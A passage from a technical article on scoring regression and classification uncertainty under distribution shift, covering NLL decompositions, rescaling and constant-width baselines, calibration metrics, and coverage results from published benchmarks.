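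Their example with Laplace noise also needs a term for the distribution's shape. The Laplace model's root mean squared error of 1.025 gives a Gaussian error term of 1.444, but its NLL was only 1.389. No normal forecast with those means and a constant width could have an NLL below 1.444, so the 0.055 difference comes from the distribution's shape. For forecasts that aren't normal, it is safer to report the squared error directly and make the comparisons below with each model's own density.

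For normal forecasts with varying widths, the split gains a third part:

$$\text{NLL} = \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\text{MSE}) - G + \tfrac12\left(\overline{z^2} - 1 - \ln\overline{z^2}\right),$$

$$G = \tfrac12\ln\text{MSE} - \overline{\ln s} - \tfrac12\ln\overline{z^2}.$$

$G$ is the gain from giving different cases different widths. It is zero for any constant $s$, and multiplying every $s$ by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so uniform widening can't raise it. On an equal mix of shifted and in-distribution points, $G$ is 0.38 for the adaptive model and zero for the other three. A model with the widths reversed, 4 on in-distribution points and 1 on shifted ones, would have a $G$ of −0.66.

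A forecast can have zero misfit and still be wrong. Fishkov and colleagues divide the expected value of any proper score into a Bayes risk, which is the score of the true distribution, and an excess risk, which is the rest. If the noise variance is still 1 on the shifted set, the true distribution's NLL there is 1.42, so the adaptive model has an excess risk of 1.39. All of that excess comes from errors in the model's means, and its widths account for those errors without reducing them.

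### Two baselines

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) points out that an NLL means little unless it is compared with others from the same probabilistic set-up. Two baselines are particularly useful under shift, and an evaluator can calculate both from a model's existing predictions.

**The same model after one rescaling.** The evaluator takes a held-out set of in-distribution cases and finds the factor $c$ that minimises the NLL when it multiplies every $s$. The part of the NLL that depends on $c$ is $\ln c + \overline{z^2}/(2c^2)$, which is lowest at

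$$c^2 = \overline{z^2}.$$

The evaluator then multiplies every prediction on both test sets by this $c$ and scores them again.

For the wide model, $\overline{z^2}$ is 1/16 on in-distribution data, so $c$ is ¼ and rescaling makes the model identical to the narrow one. Its shifted NLL rises from 2.81 to 8.92. The adaptive model already has $c = 1$, so its shifted NLL stays at 2.81, and the better-mean model's stays at 2.92. Rescaling separates the wide and adaptive models, which tied before, and puts the better-mean model well ahead of the wide one.

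This procedure is standard in recalibration, though its usual purpose there is to improve a model. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) fits one factor for the standard deviations by minimising the NLL on a separate set. It found that this worked about as well as a much more complex method and was less prone to overfitting. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) also fits a single factor after training, with the network's parameters fixed.

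In classification, the equivalent is temperature scaling. A classifier converts raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, and dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer to uniform. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that log-likelihoods are comparable only with each model at its best temperature. They call the log-likelihood at that temperature the calibrated log-likelihood.

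Their experiments used in-distribution images, and temperature scaling still changed the rankings. For an ensemble of ResNet50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image lowered the log-likelihood before temperature scaling but raised it afterward. Temperature scaling also removed much of the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks.

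Ashukha and colleagues fit the temperature on one random half of the test set, score the other half, swap the halves, and average over five random splits. This works when all the data come from one distribution. On a shifted set, it would adjust every model's uncertainty to match its average error there. The narrow model would then predict $s = 4$ and tie with the adaptive one.

*Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) is ambiguous about which data to use for fitting the temperature. Its appendix says that the temperature must come from an in-domain validation set, then gives a recipe that fits it on half of the test set. An evaluation under shift should use the in-domain validation set.

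The **constant-width baseline** keeps a model's predicted means and replaces every $s$ with the model's root mean squared error on held-out in-distribution data. If the model's rescaled widths don't beat this baseline on the shifted set, they contain no useful information about the shift. The adaptive model beats its baseline by 6.11 on that set, while the rescaled wide model only matches its own.

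A stricter comparison uses the best constant width for the pooled test data, chosen with hindsight, which gives the baseline all the benefit of uniform widening. On an equal mix, that width is $\sqrt{8.5} \approx 2.92$ and its average NLL is 2.49. The adaptive model's average is 2.11, which is lower by 0.38, the $G$ of the previous split.

Neither baseline replaces the score of the forecasts as issued. If a firm uses the wide model without rescaling it, its users will receive forecasts with $s = 4$, and the original NLL evaluates those forecasts. The rescaled score measures how well a model's widths indicate which cases are difficult.

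### Plotting the trade-off

An evaluator who doesn't want to commit to one rescaling can multiply every $s$ by a range of widening factors $k$, from about ½ to 8. For each $k$, they calculate the NLL on both test sets and plot the pair, with the in-distribution NLL on the horizontal axis and the shifted NLL on the vertical one. The points for each model form a curve. The table lists some of these points, with the in-distribution NLL first.

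| $k$ | Narrow | Adaptive | Better-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42, 8.92 | 1.42, 2.81 | 1.42, 2.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.55, 4.88 | 1.55, 2.93 | 1.55, 2.21 |
| 2 | 1.74, 3.61 | 1.74, 3.12 | 1.74, 2.11 |
| 4 | 2.34, 2.81 | 2.34, 3.72 | 2.34, 2.43 |
| 8 | 3.01, 3.12 | 3.01, 4.39 | 3.01, 3.03 |

The wide model doesn't need a column because it is the narrow model with $k = 4$. Anyone can turn one into the other without retraining, so the wide model's shifted NLL isn't evidence of a better method. The adaptive model's starting point lies far below the narrow model's curve. Matching the adaptive model's shifted NLL would worsen the narrow model's in-distribution NLL by 0.92.

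Along the curve, doubling the narrow model's widths worsens the in-distribution score by 0.32 and improves the shifted score by 5.31. Doubling them again worsens the first by another 0.60 and improves the second by only 0.81. Beyond $k = 4$, both scores get worse. Moderate widening therefore captures most of the benefit under shift, and widening much further substantially worsens the in-distribution score for little or no extra benefit.

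The better-mean model at $k = 2$ scores better than the wide model on both sets. It scores better than the adaptive model on shifted inputs but worse in-distribution, so the choice depends on how many shifted cases the user expects. The ideal model would have the better means and use $s = 2$ only on shifted inputs, scoring 1.42 in-distribution and 2.11 under shift.

Tohme, Vanslette and Youcef-Toumi (2021), in *Reliable Neural Networks for Regression Uncertainty Estimation*, report a result that calls for this kind of plot. They replaced the NLL in training with a more lenient loss, the negative log of the probability that the forecast falls within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the outcome:

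$$-\ln\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{y + \epsilon - m}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{y - \epsilon - m}{s}\right)\right].$$

They trained ensembles of five networks with this loss and compared them with Deep Ensembles, a widely used method that trains several networks on the NLL and combines their predictions. Their method predicted better on test sets of outlying samples, but they acknowledge that the tolerance increases bias on in-distribution data.

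Uniform widening would produce a similar pattern, but the loss doesn't obviously cause such widening. Apart from a constant, the loss is the log score of the forecast after adding uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. That noise has variance $\epsilon^2/3$, so the best $s^2$ is roughly that much below the mean squared error. The improvement could therefore have come from better means or from widths that grow in the right places. If Tohme and colleagues' models lay below the Deep Ensembles' curve, widening alone couldn't explain the improvement.

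### Does the width track the error?

A model's predicted widths can adapt to the input but grow on the wrong cases. The usual check groups cases by predicted width $s$ and compares width with error within each group. This grouping is safe because $s$ is known before the outcome.

1. Combine the in-distribution and shifted test sets and sort the cases by $s$.
2. Divide them into bins of equal size.
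3. In each bin $b$, calculate the root mean squared error, $\text{RMSE}_b$, and the root of the average predicted variance, $\text{RMV}_b$.
4. Plot one against the other. If the widths are right, the points lie near the diagonal.

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) summarises the plot over $B$ bins:

$$\text{ENCE} = \frac1B\sum_b\frac{\left|\text{RMV}_b - \text{RMSE}_b\right|}{\text{RMV}_b}.$$

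It is zero for the adaptive model, but Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* that it can also be zero for a model with the same width everywhere, if that width matches the average error. It is zero for the wide model on the shifted set alone. On the equal mix, it would also be zero for a constant $s$ of 2.92, since sorting by a constant puts the cases into arbitrary bins. Ashukha and colleagues describe a similar flaw in the corresponding measure for classifiers, which is lowest for constant uniform predictions.

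*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* therefore pairs the ENCE with the coefficient of variation of the predicted widths, $C_v$, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. On the equal mix, $C_v$ is 0.6 for the adaptive model and zero for the wide one. But it is also 0.6 for the model with its widths backwards, so a high $C_v$ is good evidence only if the ENCE also shows that the widths match the size of the errors.

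Lakara and colleagues computed both measures for temperature forecasts from the Shifts dataset, a benchmark built to contain real distributional shift. They compared a single model of boosted decision trees with an ensemble of ten. The single model's widths varied more, with a $C_v$ of 0.550 against 0.387, but they matched its errors less closely, with an ENCE of 3.551 against 1.084. An ENCE above 1 requires at least one bin where the error is more than twice the predicted width, so even the ensemble was badly overconfident for some forecasts.

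They also proposed merging the two measures into the logarithm of $\text{ENCE} + 1/C_v$. This penalises a constant width, but it rewards variation in the widths whether or not the errors vary. If a shifted set is equally difficult throughout, a constant width is correct, but the combined measure would score it as a failure. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids this.

We can also test whether $s$ separates shifted inputs from in-distribution ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input has a larger $s$ than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, counting ties as half. It is 1 for the adaptive model and 0.5 for the others. Ashukha and colleagues consider this comparison fair because every model has to separate the same two groups. They reject comparing classifiers by the AUC for detecting their own mistakes, because each model makes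 different mistakes and so faces a different task.

But the AUC doesn't measure the size of the difference. A model with $s = 1$ on familiar inputs and 1.01 on shifted ones would also get an AUC of 1, and its shifted NLL would still be about 8.77. The AUC shows whether a model detects the shift, but an evaluator also needs the binned plot to check whether its predictions widen enough.

A simpler check is to correlate $s$ with the absolute residual, but the correlation can be well below 1 even when every width is right, because a single residual is often small by chance when $s$ is large. The adaptive model's widths are all right on the equal mix, for example, and its correlation is only 0.56 if the residuals are normal with mean zero.

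Distinguishing the two kinds of model matters more when the range of errors is wider. In an illustration with the object detector DETR, Harakeh and Waslander found that the variance with the best NLL was about 100 times lower for accurate boxes than for inaccurate ones, so no constant width can suit both groups. The corresponding factor in $s$ is about ten, compared with four in the example here.

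Ensembles can produce adaptive widths without special training for shift. The variance of the pooled forecast is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Tohme and colleagues explain that the members tend to agree where there are training data and disagree elsewhere. If every member predicts $s = 1$, the pooled $s$ rises to 4 when the standard deviation of their means is about 3.9.

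*Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) instead trains a model to be uncertain on artificial inputs away from the data. In its test on a noisy curve, the estimated noise followed the real noise within the training range, while the epistemic uncertainty was constant within that range and rose outside it. A standard version of the method, without the artificial inputs, failed to extrapolate correctly. However, the widths far from the data revert to the model's prior, so they are an assumption that the binned check is still needed to test.

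### Is widening for an expected shift honest?

A forecaster who expects a shift but can't tell which cases it will affect has a good reason to widen every prediction. Some would call this honest, since the errors will be larger, and others hedging, since it improves the score while hiding that the forecaster doesn't know where the model fails.

The hedging theorem by Buchweitz and colleagues formalizes the case for widening predictions. In an exponential family, the member with the best expected NLL is the one whose expected value of the statistic $T$ equals the average of $T$ over the possible test distributions. For a normal distribution with a known mean, $T$ is the squared deviation from that mean, so the best $s^2$ is the average test variance.

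In the earlier example, where the training scale was 1 and the test scale was equally likely to be ½ or 2, this gave $s = 1.46$. Both test scales differ from the training scale by a factor of 2, but widening still raises the expected log-likelihood because doubling the scale adds 3 to the variance while halving it removes only 0.75. With these two scales, some widening helps whenever the chance of the larger one is above 20%.

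The gain is modest compared with what better information would bring.

| Forecast | Expected NLL |
|---|---|
| Normal with the training scale, $s = 1$ | 1.98 |
| Best single normal, $s = 1.46$ | 1.80 |
| Equal mixture of the two possible normals | 1.67 |
| Normal with the right scale for each case | 1.42 |

The best single normal gains 0.19, about a third of the 0.56 a forecaster could gain by recognising the scale of each case. An equal mixture of the two possible distributions does better than any single normal, and Buchweitz and colleagues note that the corresponding mixture is always optimal if the forecaster knows how the test scale is distributed. Their theorem concerns forecasters who don't know that distribution, or who must choose from one family of distributions.

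A forecaster who believes that both scales are equally likely should issue the mixture under any proper score. If the forecast must come from a single family, whether to widen or narrow it can depend on the score. Buchweitz and colleagues show that, with exponentially distributed outcomes, a forecaster should widen under the CRPS and narrow under the quadratic score. An honest statement of belief wouldn't change with the scoring rule, so this adjustment is partly a response to the rule.

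Buchweitz and colleagues also question what honesty means when few forecasts in practice represent anyone's beliefs. A neural network's $s$ comes from a training procedure that usually assumes no shift. Widening $s$ by hand may bring the forecast closer to what its developer believes, in which case leaving it unchanged would be less honest.

A better score can also easily lead an evaluator to credit a wider model with detecting shift when it has not. In one simulation by Deshpande and colleagues, a Bayesian regression had the right form but only ten training observations, and there was no shift. Some artificially widened versions had a better test log-likelihood than the exact posterior, although widening further eventually made the score worse. This was a single dataset, and no forecast would have beaten the exact posterior's on average over parameters drawn from the prior.

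The objection to uniform widening is strongest when people have to act on individual predictions. Suppose half of a courier firm's deliveries come from an unfamiliar district, where the adaptive model and the wide model have the same NLL, and a dispatcher can check half of all deliveries by hand. With the adaptive model, the firm can send the deliveries with the widest predictions to the dispatcher, and the remaining deliveries have an MSE of 1. The wide model gives every delivery the same $s$, so the firm has to choose at random, and the remaining deliveries have an expected MSE of 8.5.

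Much of the disagreement depends on whether the inputs reveal the shift, as they often do under covariate shift. If every unfamiliar delivery is over 10 km, forecasts should be wide for those deliveries and narrow for the rest, and a uniformly wide model fails to use the distance information it already has. When the inputs don't reveal the change, as with the lower speed limits, a wider forecast for every trip is the best the model can do until new data arrive.

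Even then, the amount of widening should match the share of shifted cases the developer says they expect. In the four-model example, a forecaster who expects a share $p$ of shifted cases and can't identify them should choose $s^2 = 1 + 15p$. That gives an $s$ of 2.35 if $p$ is 30%, and reaches the wide model's 4 only if the forecaster expects every case to be shifted. Asking the developer for $p$ before the test and checking the widths against it makes it much harder to justify arbitrarily wide predictions as a response to expected shift.

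## What published evaluations under shift have found

Published evaluations differ in how well they can distinguish a model that becomes less certain on unfamiliar inputs from one that is uncertain everywhere. The studies from 2019 to 2023 are now mostly outdated as a guide to which methods work best, but their results still show what each metric can miss. The most detailed regression benchmark covered here dates from October 2026.

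### Classifiers on corrupted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset with ten classes, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The distortions change the inputs but not the labels, so the scores stay proper.

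They compared an ordinary network with several alternatives, including the same network after temperature scaling on undistorted validation images, an ensemble of ten networks, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at prediction time and averages the results. The table gives each method's median score over all the distorted test sets.

| Method | NLL, CIFAR-10 | Brier, CIFAR-10 | NLL, ImageNet | Brier, ImageNet |
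|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.120 | 0.425 | 2.912 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.871 | 0.392 | 2.837 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.771 | 0.349 | 3.046 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble | 0.653 | 0.299 | 2.446 | 0.667 |

Temperature scaling adjusts every prediction in the same way, so it can't help a network recognise a distorted image. Yet on CIFAR-10 it closes 53% of the gap in median NLL between the ordinary network and the ensemble, though only 26% of the gap in Brier score. On ImageNet the figures are 16% and 11%, so lowering confidence uniformly explains much less of the ensemble's lead there. Some of the rest comes from the ensemble classifying more of the distorted images correctly.

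The comparison doesn't include a temperature-scaled ensemble, so it can't show how much of the ensemble's lead would remain if every model were evaluated at its own best temperature, as Ashukha and colleagues later recommended.

Better calibration did not always come with a better NLL or Brier score. On ImageNet, dropout had a median calibration error of 0.043, against 0.102 for the ordinary network, but it was worse on both scores. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low under mild distortion, but the error rose considerably as the distortion grew.

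Ovadia and colleagues also tested models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. They created a shift by replacing categorical inputs with random values. About a quarter of the examples were clicks, so a forecast of 25% for every advertisement would have an NLL of about 0.56 however strong the shift. The ensemble's median NLL was 0.552, dropout's was 0.577 and the ordinary network's was 0.788. Only the ensemble did better than this constant forecast, and only slightly. Temperature scaling gave a worse median than the ordinary network, at 0.829.

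On the same data, a network with an approximate Bayesian last layer had a median NLL of 0.633, much better than the ordinary network's, but its median Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.396 against 0.385.

A fully Bayesian version, trained by stochastic variational inference (SVI), had an NLL of 7.479 and a Brier score of 0.512 at every quartile of the shifted sets. These figures are consistent with a model that gives every advertisement almost no chance of a click. Such a model looks mediocre by Brier score, since a constant forecast of 25% would score 0.375, but very bad by NLL, which penalizes each missed click by about 30.

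SVI did much better on handwritten digits. It had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test images but the best Brier score once the digits were heavily rotated or moved. It was also the least confident method, so the score may have rewarded vagueness. In SVI's defence, Ovadia and colleagues point out that its high-confidence predictions were more accurate than those of any other method. But a classifier that was uniformly less confident could also pass that test. Lowering every confidence leaves only the surest predictions above a fixed threshold such as 0.9, and those are more likely to be right. Comparing accuracy on a fixed share of each model's most confident predictions, such as the top 20%, would remove this advantage.

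Their experiment on newsgroup posts comes closer to answering the question. They compared the entropy of each model's predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, on familiar topics and on topics left out of training. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics. Temperature scaling did not raise entropy much. In their 2026 survey, which focuses on classification, Gillis and Trappenberg still call ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty quality.

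### Regression models tested in a gap

For regression, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, designed a test that severely penalizes narrow predictions. They took nine standard datasets from the UCI repository. For each input variable, they sorted the cases by that variable, removed the middle third as a test set and trained on the rest, so a dataset with eight inputs gives eight "gap splits". They also tested every method on ordinary random splits.

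The methods differ in how they approximate the posterior over a network's weights. Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the best weights. Its sampled version draws sets of weights and runs the network with each. Its linearised version treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights. The table shows results for networks with one hidden layer on the "naval" dataset, which is about the wear of ships' gas turbines. The signs of the log-likelihoods are reversed to give NLLs.

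| Method | NLL, random splits | NLL, gap splits |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | −5.75 | 885.51 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −6.04 | 1,961.52 |
| Linearised Laplace | −6.40 | 15.66 |
| Sampled Laplace | −3.19 | −2.20 |

If the mean-field forecasts were normal and no wider in the gap than on the random splits, an NLL of 1,961.52 would imply a root-mean-square residual of about 63 predicted standard deviations. The random-split results show no sign of this, since mean-field inference has one of the better scores there.

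Sampled Laplace had the best score of the four in the gap, but it is probably the least useful. On a simple one-dimensional problem, it fitted so poorly that its error bars filled the whole plot. On naval, it scored 3.21 worse than linearised Laplace on the random splits and 17.86 better in the gap, a pattern much like that of the courier firm's model B. That advantage disappeared in networks with two hidden layers, where sampled Laplace had an NLL of 51.99 in the gap, against 20.76 for linearised Laplace.

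Foong and colleagues avoided being misled by requiring a method both to do well on the random splits and to avoid failing badly in the gaps. Only linearised Laplace met both conditions. Even so, its NLL on the naval dataset was 22 higher on the gap splits than on the random splits, so it was far from well calibrated in the gap.

They could also explain the mean-field failure without relying on scores. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If the input weights are fixed and the output weights $w_i$ are independent, the variance of the network's output at input $x$ is

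$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}[w_i]\,\phi(a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}[b],$$

where $\phi(a) = \max(a, 0)$, each $a_i$ is linear in $x$, and $b$ is the output bias. Every squared term is a convex function of $x$, so the sum is convex too. Between two inputs, a convex function never rises above the larger of its values at those inputs. A network of this kind that is certain on both sides of a gap therefore has to be certain inside it. The proof doesn't cover networks whose input weights are also uncertain, but the one that Foong and colleagues trained on the one-dimensional problem behaved the same way.

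The large differences came from only two of the nine datasets, naval and energy. On the other seven, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace scored about equally well, so an average over all nine would depend almost entirely on the naval and energy results.

*Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019) also found extremely low log-likelihoods on the energy and naval datasets for models that rely on a single best set of weights. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) tested a method that widens predictions away from the training data, and found the largest benefit where variational inference was most overconfident, as on naval. Widening all predictions equally would also help most there, so the improvement in log-likelihood doesn't show that distance mattered. A separate plot of the method's error bars is better evidence,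 because the bars are wider farther from the training data.

### Coverage on shifted images

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, measured coverage instead of likelihood. Their benchmark has eight image datasets with a shift, plus four variants of the synthetic ones. The tasks include estimating heart volume from ultrasound and regional wealth from satellite photographs. In the wealth task, the training and test images come from different African countries.

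Before testing, they adjusted every method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of the validation cases, which came from the same distribution as the training data. This adjustment resembles the rescaling baseline described earlier, but it moves the ends of each interval by a fixed amount instead of multiplying the width. Like rescaling, it removes most of the benefit of predicting wide intervals everywhere.

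All five methods that made a prediction for every case had coverage close to 90% on the two synthetic datasets without a shift. None reached 90% on any of the six real datasets. In one synthetic task, counting cells in microscope images, the training images contained 51 to 150 cells and the test images contained 1 to 200. Coverage on that task fell to between 50% and 59%.

Even those figures may overstate how well the methods cover unfamiliar images. If the test counts are spread evenly, half the images fall in the familiar range. Coverage of 90% on that half would contribute 45 percentage points to the overall figure, leaving coverage of only about 10% to 27% on the unfamiliar half.

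Gustafsson and colleagues reported average interval length only on the validation data, so their results don't show directly whether a method widened its intervals under shift. Two of the medical datasets show why this matters, one for the heart-volume task and one for estimating the area of cell nuclei in tissue images. The two methods here are conformal prediction, which gives every case an interval of the same length, and an ensemble of five networks, each predicting a normal distribution.

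| Task and method | Interval length, validation | Coverage, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Heart volume, conformal | 47.5 | 60% |
| Heart volume, ensemble | 40.0 | 80% |
| Cell nuclei, conformal | 994 | 84% |
| Cell nuclei, ensemble | 1,109 | 55% |

On heart volume, the ensemble starts with shorter intervals than the conformal model but covers more of the shifted outcomes, so it must have widened its intervals on the shifted images, predicted them more accurately, or both. On cell nuclei, it starts with longer intervals but covers far fewer outcomes, so either its intervals shrank on the shifted images or its predictions deteriorated much more than the conformal model's. Interval lengths and prediction errors on the shifted images would show which explanation is correct in each case.

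Recognising unfamiliar inputs didn't necessarily identify the cases with large errors. Gustafsson and colleagues also tried rejecting images whose internal network features looked unusual. On the heart volume task, this rejected about 29% of the test images but raised coverage on the rest only from 73% to 75%.

### Three degrees of shift in engineering data

Lawal and colleagues reported coverage, width, error and an interval score together in their October 2026 benchmark. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets under the in-distribution, soft and hard conditions described earlier, with five random seeds for each.

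In five datasets, the hard shift requires models to extrapolate: they must predict the strength of older concrete, the heating load of buildings with more glazing, a power plant's output in hotter weather, the resistance of faster yachts, or turbine wear in ships at higher speeds. In the other two, the inputs overlap but their relationship to the outcome changes, because jet engines develop a new kind of fault in one and air-quality sensors enter their first winter in the other.

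All 12 methods aim for 95% coverage. The table leaves out one whose coverage isn't comparable because it can decline to answer. Results for the other 11 are averaged over the seven datasets and ordered by coverage under the hard shift. Interval widths and root mean squared errors are fractions of each dataset's target range. The last column is each method's average rank on the interval score, from 1 (best) to 11.

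| Method | Coverage, in-distribution | Coverage, hard | Width, hard | Error, hard | Mean rank, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.214 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.209 | 5.7 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.229 | 4.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.362 | 6.0 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.190 | 5.0 |
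| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.186 | 4.4 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.303 | 7.0 |
| Boosted-tree quantiles | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.190 | 7.1 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.180 | 6.0 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.391 | 7.0 |
| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.185 | 7.9 |

Average coverage declined much less under the soft shift, but coverage in some groups of cases declined more than the average. The deep ensemble covered 91% of outcomes overall and 81% in its worst group. The conformal Gaussian process did better, covering 94% overall and 90% in its worst group, because the width of its intervals depends on distance from the training data.

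The two Gaussian-process methods have the highest coverage under the hard shift and the widest intervals. A Gaussian process predicts each outcome from similar training cases, and a function called the kernel determines how fast similarity declines with distance. Its predicted variance is

$$s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^\top\left(K + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x + \sigma^2,$$

where $K$ contains the similarities among the training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_x$ contains their similarities to the new input $x$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Near the training data, the middle term removes most of the initial uncertainty $k(x,x)$. Far away, $\mathbf{k}_x$ approaches zero and the full uncertainty returns.

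The table supports this account over the alternative that the Gaussian process gave equally wide intervals everywhere. Its average error in distribution was 0.044, so if the errors were normally distributed, intervals about 0.17 wide would give 95% coverage. Intervals 0.56 wide, as under the hard shift, should have covered almost every point in distribution, but the actual coverage was 93%. By this rough estimate, the interval widths more than tripled under the hard shift, while the errors grew almost fivefold.

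However, the added width doesn't depend on how large the errors are in the new region. With a fixed kernel on the naval data, the Gaussian process covered every outcome under the hard shift, but its intervals were on average 1.99 times as wide as the target range. An interval spanning exactly the target range would also cover every outcome and have an interval score of 1.00, about half the Gaussian process's 1.99. Another choice of kernel reduced the average width to 1.39 and the coverage to 0.80. Its interval score can't be lower than its average width, so it also scores worse than the target-range interval, which ignores the inputs.

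Without the naval dataset, the Gaussian process's average width in the table would fall from 0.56 to about 0.42.

### Did the interval score reward width?

Methods with wider intervals tended to have better mean ranks, as we should expect when every method is overconfident on average. Across the 11 rows of the table, the rank correlation with a better mean rank is about 0.52 for greater width and about 0.72 for higher coverage. NGBoost, a boosted-tree method that predicts a normal distribution, has the narrowest intervals, the lowest coverage and the worst rank.

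But the quantile forest, a tree method, had the best mean rank. It covered 55% of outcomes with intervals less than half as wide as those of either Gaussian-process method. The conformal Gaussian process covered 20 percentage points more but ranked slightly worse. Under the interval score, the penalty for wider intervals often outweighed the gain from extra coverage.

Some methods ranked well despite covering too few outcomes. On the yacht data, the conformal Gaussian process had the best interval score but covered only 32% of outcomes. Under the soft shift, NGBoost had the best mean rank, 4.3, because its intervals were narrow, though it covered only 81% of outcomes. Its mean rank was the worst under the hard shift.

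These ranks are also weak evidence that the methods really differ. No method had the best interval score on more than two datasets, and a Friedman test, which checks for consistent differences in rank, gave $p = 0.63$. The test has little power with only seven datasets, and Lawal and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to detect a difference, not as proof that the methods are equally good.

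Lawal and colleagues' article doesn't show whether the NLL ranks the methods with wide predictions higher than the interval score does. They calculated the NLL and CRPS for the five methods that predict normal distributions (the Gaussian process, the Bayesian network, dropout, the deep ensemble and NGBoost). But they ranked the methods only by interval score, gave no values for the NLL or CRPS in the article, and left the results for individual datasets to a supplement.

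The naval example suggests how the two scores might differ. An interval 1.99 times the target range corresponds to a predicted standard deviation of about half the range. If outcomes are measured in units of that range, a uniform forecast over the range has an NLL of zero. A normal forecast with the Gaussian process's average width would have an NLL of about 0.24, plus a contribution from its errors. The excess width alone therefore adds less to the NLL than the 0.69 penalty for one doubling of the spread, but it doubles the loss under the interval score. A very wide method could therefore rank higher under the NLL if its competitors were badly overconfident, but only the scores for each dataset could confirm that.

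### Why the widths were wrong

Most of the loss in coverage occurred where predictions also got worse. Across 77 combinations of method and dataset, Lawal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the growth in error and the fall in coverage. Gustafsson and colleagues had found a similar relationship on most of their image datasets. In the 2026 benchmark, the median method's error grew by a factor of 1.4 on the power-plant and jet-engine data but by a factor of 70 on the yacht data. On the yacht data, an interval that was the right width for the training conditions would have to become about 70 times as wide to keep the same coverage.

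The tree methods couldn't widen in this way because a tree gives the same prediction for every input beyond its last split. On the heating data, models trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing were tested on buildings with 40%. In one run shown as an illustration, the quantile forest and conformalised quantile regression still predicted a load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value learned at 25% glazing, when the observed average was 25.4, and their intervals didn't move to the right place either. Coverage for the tree methods on this dataset was between 2% and 4%.

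Low average error therefore did not guarantee good coverage. Split conformal prediction had the lowest error of the 11 methods under the hard shift, but it covered only 48% of outcomes. Its intervals have the same width everywhere, so this is a real-data example of the better-mean model's problem.

The deep ensemble had a different problem. Under the hard shift, it usually gave wider intervals to the cases it predicted worse, and the median rank correlation between its interval widths and absolute errors was 0.65 across the datasets. But its intervals were too narrow and covered only 60% of outcomes. If a model's errors on a single dataset were normal and centred on zero, and its intervals were all too narrow by the same factor, raising coverage from 60% to 95% would require intervals about 2.3 times as wide.

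Rescaling the ensemble's intervals on in-distribution data would probably not give that factor, since they already covered 96% of outcomes there. Lawal and colleagues didn't test any such rescaling. They suggest that a factor fitted to outcomes from the shifted conditions could restore coverage and keep the useful ordering of the cases. Such a factor could not do the same for the boosted-tree quantiles or the quantile forest, whose widths had a median correlation with error of only 0.22 to 0.23.

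The kind of shift mattered more than the choice of method. Average coverage across the 11 methods was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed. The Gaussian processes lost their advantage on the air-quality data, where their coverage of 71% to 72% was the lowest of any method. The test inputs overlapped with the training inputs, so distance from the training data was little help in detecting the shift. Inputs also overlapped in the jet-engine data, where the conformal Gaussian process covered 99% of outcomes, so overlap alone doesn't predict which methods will fail.

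On the air-quality data, all four methods that Lawal and colleagues followed over time covered 93% to 97% of held-out readings from before December. In one run, the Gaussian process then covered only 69% to 74% of readings in each month from December to March. The drop came as soon as the season changed, so a firm that monitored coverage only until the end of November would have had no warning.

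## Running the comparison and reporting it

Even with a well-chosen shifted test set, an evaluator can pick the wrong model by choosing the score after seeing the results, tuning on the test labels, or not noticing that a single delivery determined the ranking. Some of these mistakes can't be undone, so the order of the steps matters.

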